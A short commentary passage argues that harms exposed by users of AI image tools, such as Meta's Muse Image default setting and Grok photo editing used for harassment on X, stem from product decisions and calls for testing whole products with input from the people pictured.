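Many of the harms that users have exposed came from product decisions more than from failures of the model, so a test of the model would have missed them. Muse Image worked as Meta had designed it, and people objected to the default setting. Grok's photo editing became a means of mass harassment because X let anyone use it in reply to a stranger's post. To catch such problems before release, a company would have to test the whole product, including its settings, consider who is likely to use it, and ask the people in the photographs what they think.
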